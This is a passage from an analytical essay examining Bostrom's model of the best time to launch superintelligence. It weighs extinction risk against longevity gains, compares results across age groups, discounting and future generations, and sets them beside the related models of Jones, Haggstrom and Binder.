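This correction changes the numbers but not the structure of the argument. Launching immediately is still best when the risk is low and falling slowly, and the best wait is under twenty years even when the risk is 80%. But the correction matters most for risks of around 10 to 50%, the range in which many of the people who disagree about slowing AI would estimate the risk to be.

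The rising hazard also changes how slow trials and delivery affect the best wait. This table gives that wait in years, again for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Gain from a successful launch | Hazard before treatment | Treatments arrive at once | Treatments arrive after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | Constant, 2.5% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 1,400 years of life | Rising from 0.77% | 8.3 | 3.5 |
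| 20 extra years | Constant, 2.5% | 10.8 | 14 |
| 20 extra years | Rising from 0.77% | 15 | 12 |

A lag between launching AI and getting treatments is a reason to wait slightly longer if the death rate is constant, but a reason to launch earlier if the death rate rises over time. If treatments take 20 years to arrive, postponing the launch by a year means one more year of deaths 20 years from now, when the people alive today will be older and dying at about twice the present rate. Slow medical progress therefore doesn't strengthen the case for delay, at least for someone who counts only people now alive. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because assuming a steady rise probably overstates the death rate 20 years from now.

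The smaller gain still lengthens the best wait before launch, from about 8 years to 15 with immediate treatment and from about 3.5 to 12 with the lag. So whether AI can reverse ageing matters more than how soon treatment arrives, but with realistic death rates the difference in importance is much smaller than in the original model.

### Different answers for young and old people

An average also hides large differences in the best launch date between age groups. Bostrom points out that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones. The table shows how much earlier, using the death rates from the section on ageing. It assumes the most favourable case, in which a successful launch immediately gives everyone 1,400 years of life, and the same 20% risk, falling by 10% a year.

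| Age now | Yearly risk of death | Best wait for that person |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07% | 19 years |
| 40 | 0.18% | 14 years |
| 60 | 1% | 5 years |
| 80 | 5.7% | None |

A 30-year-old already has the mortality rate that superintelligence is assumed to bring, so launching early would give that person almost no benefit for the first decade or so.

For very old people, the case for launching AI soon depends on treatments arriving quickly. An 80-year-old has about nine years left on average and only a 5% chance of living another 20. If AI-designed treatments took 20 years to arrive and then added 20 years of life, they would give that person less than one extra year on average. A launch with a 20% risk of immediate death would take away almost two years on average, so the 80-year-old would be better off if AI were never launched.

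Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. He rejects a view that would favour a later launch, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. One of his reasons is that old people don't seem to agree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Wanting to live another year in the present world counts against the idea that life loses most of its value at 70, though it is only weak evidence about how someone would value a thousandth year of life.

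People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild who can wait decades, and the grandchild might prefer an earlier one for the grandmother's sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Discounting, risk aversion and quality of life

The basic model values a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, later years count for less, so 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years at full value, and an ordinary remaining life of 40 years is worth 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, down from 35 times as much. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%, or to 15% if people would gain only 20 years.

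Discounting has a smaller effect on the best time to wait before launch. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom finds that discounting lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If people would gain only 20 years of life, the same formula gives a wait of 13 years, two more than without discounting.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He uses a typical estimate from health economics of how quickly extra years lose value for people.

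A higher quality of life after launch has the opposite effect. If life after launch were twice as good as life now, the best choice in the model's 20% case would be to launch immediately, even with discounting. Adding risk aversion makes the best wait 1.1 years.

In the basic model, with no discounting and a gain of only 20 years of life, the best wait before launch is 10.8 years. It falls to 4.2 years if the years after the launch are also twice as good, and to about one year if they are ten times as good. Someone who doubts the medical forecasts could therefore still favor an earlier launch if they believed strongly enough that AI would make life better. But their argument would then rest mainly on wealth, leisure and happiness rather than on the number of people who die each day.

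### If mortality changes before the launch

Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. In one version of his fuller model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% after that. This version also includes discounting, risk aversion and a doubled quality of life. The next table gives the best length of pause once such a system exists, for different changes in mortality during the pause.

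| Mortality hazard during the pause | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/40 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 1/20 | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400, with discounting at 1.5% instead of 3% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

The same numbers recur because safety progress slows sharply after 1.3 years and again after 6.3 years, which makes those natural times to launch.

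In the third row, medicine has already reduced mortality as much as the launch is supposed to. The pauses are longer but not endless, because people still want the better life they expect after the launch and discount the future at 3%. In the last row, where people are more patient, the pauses are much longer. The actual hazard of 0.77% lies between 1/40 and 1/1,400, so for the next few years the right pause is probably between those in the first and third rows.

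An expected fall in mortality would have some of the same effect on the best launch time as an actual fall. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that treatments would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. He thinks that if mortality changes dramatically shortly before the launch, it is more likely to rise, through new bioweapons, swarms of drones or a major war.

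He doubts that deaths would fall quickly before the launch because trials and delivery are slow, but they would still be slow right after it. Superintelligence might design much better drugs than a slightly weaker system, but factories would still need time to make them and patients would need time to take them. The immediate fall in mortality he assumes after launch is hard to reconcile with his doubts about the period just before it.

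Bostrom also doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to make great progress without superintelligence, although this could change the best launch date by decades. In a reply to a reader, he agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for people now alive, and said that AI short of superintelligence might help produce them. He wrote that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, the same outlook would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development". His view on this point is close to that of people who want to pause the most powerful general models while continuing to use AI in medicine.

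Bostrom's advice to hurry before a launchable system exists depends more on the assumed mortality hazard. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by only 5% a year until it arrives. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, he finds it best to develop the system immediately, if that is possible, and launch it 1.3 years later. Without discounting or improved quality of life, hurrying makes sense at an annual hazard of 2.5% if the risk left at launch is below 32%, but at 0.77% the risk must be below 12%. The 1.3 years of safety work would reduce a 50% initial risk to about 26%, so the advice would reverse at the lower hazard. A 20% initial risk would fall to about 10%, and hurrying would still be best at either hazard.

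### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer, and the planner can tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

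For example, suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and that a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in that year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, then after *T* years well-being has risen from 6 to 6 + 0.1*T*, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−0.01*T*). The product of the two is highest at 40 years, when the total risk of extinction is 33%.

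If extra income loses its value faster, so that well-being is 7 − e^(−0.1*T*), the best time to stop is after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Even infinite wealth would then raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it.

Longer life doesn't run into that limit, because a second century of life is worth as much as the first in this calculation. If AI doubled people's lifespans without changing their incomes, it would double the total well-being in each life, and by the same reasoning a risk of up to 50% would be acceptable in both cases. Extra income, by contrast, adds much less well-being when people are already rich. Robert Hall and Jones used the same idea in earlier work to explain why richer societies spend a growing share of their income on health.

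In Jones's framework, as in Bostrom's, the premise that AI would rapidly reduce mortality is the main justification for taking large risks. Without it, the acceptable risk depends on how much people value becoming very rich, and under one common assumption they should take very little risk for that.

Jones's later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) considers spending money on safety as well as delaying launch. It argues that spending at least 1% of national income a year could be justified even for people who give no weight to future generations. In the basic timing model, extra money would be valuable if it sped up safety work. With a starting risk of 20%, if the risk fell by 20% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would rise from eight months to 3.2 years, because each year of waiting would reduce the risk more. The risk at launch would then be 9.8%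 instead of 18.6%.

### Counting future generations

These estimates of the best launch date leave out people who are not yet alive. The mathematician Haggstrom objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, and also objects that the model counts only the length and quality of living people's own lives, when many of them, including Haggstrom, care about future generations. Haggstrom expects that most people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, would reject the whole idea rather than name even 1%. This guess is not based on a survey, but it is hard to dismiss. Haggstrom would also want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk.

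In reply to similar criticism from readers, Bostrom said he does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks that part deserves separate study. He also warns in the paper that its models don't support any particular policy by themselves. Haggstrom anticipated this answer and rejects it, arguing that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the one that counts future generations. Haggstrom also dreads the paper reaching policymakers.

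Even limited concern for the future makes the best wait much longer. In the basic model, with its high constant hazard, the best wait for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year is eight months. It rises to seven years if people value humanity's survival as much as the 1,400 years that each of them hopes to gain, and to about 28 years if they value it ten times as much. These figures ignore the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity first.

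That chance is the main reason to hurry in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which tries only to make humanity as likely as possible to survive. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to other causes of extinction. If these have a constant yearly probability δ, the launch should go ahead once its risk has fallen to

δ ÷ (δ + *r*).

Binder's rule is the same as Bostrom's, except that it assumes an endless life after the launch and replaces the mortality hazard with the background risk of extinction, δ. In Binder's example, δ is 0.1% a year and the risk of launching falls by 10% a year, so the highest acceptable risk is just under 1%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's basic model. If the risk in Binder's example started at 20%, humanity would wait 29 years. A cure for ageing would not change the launch date unless it also changed the chance of extinction.
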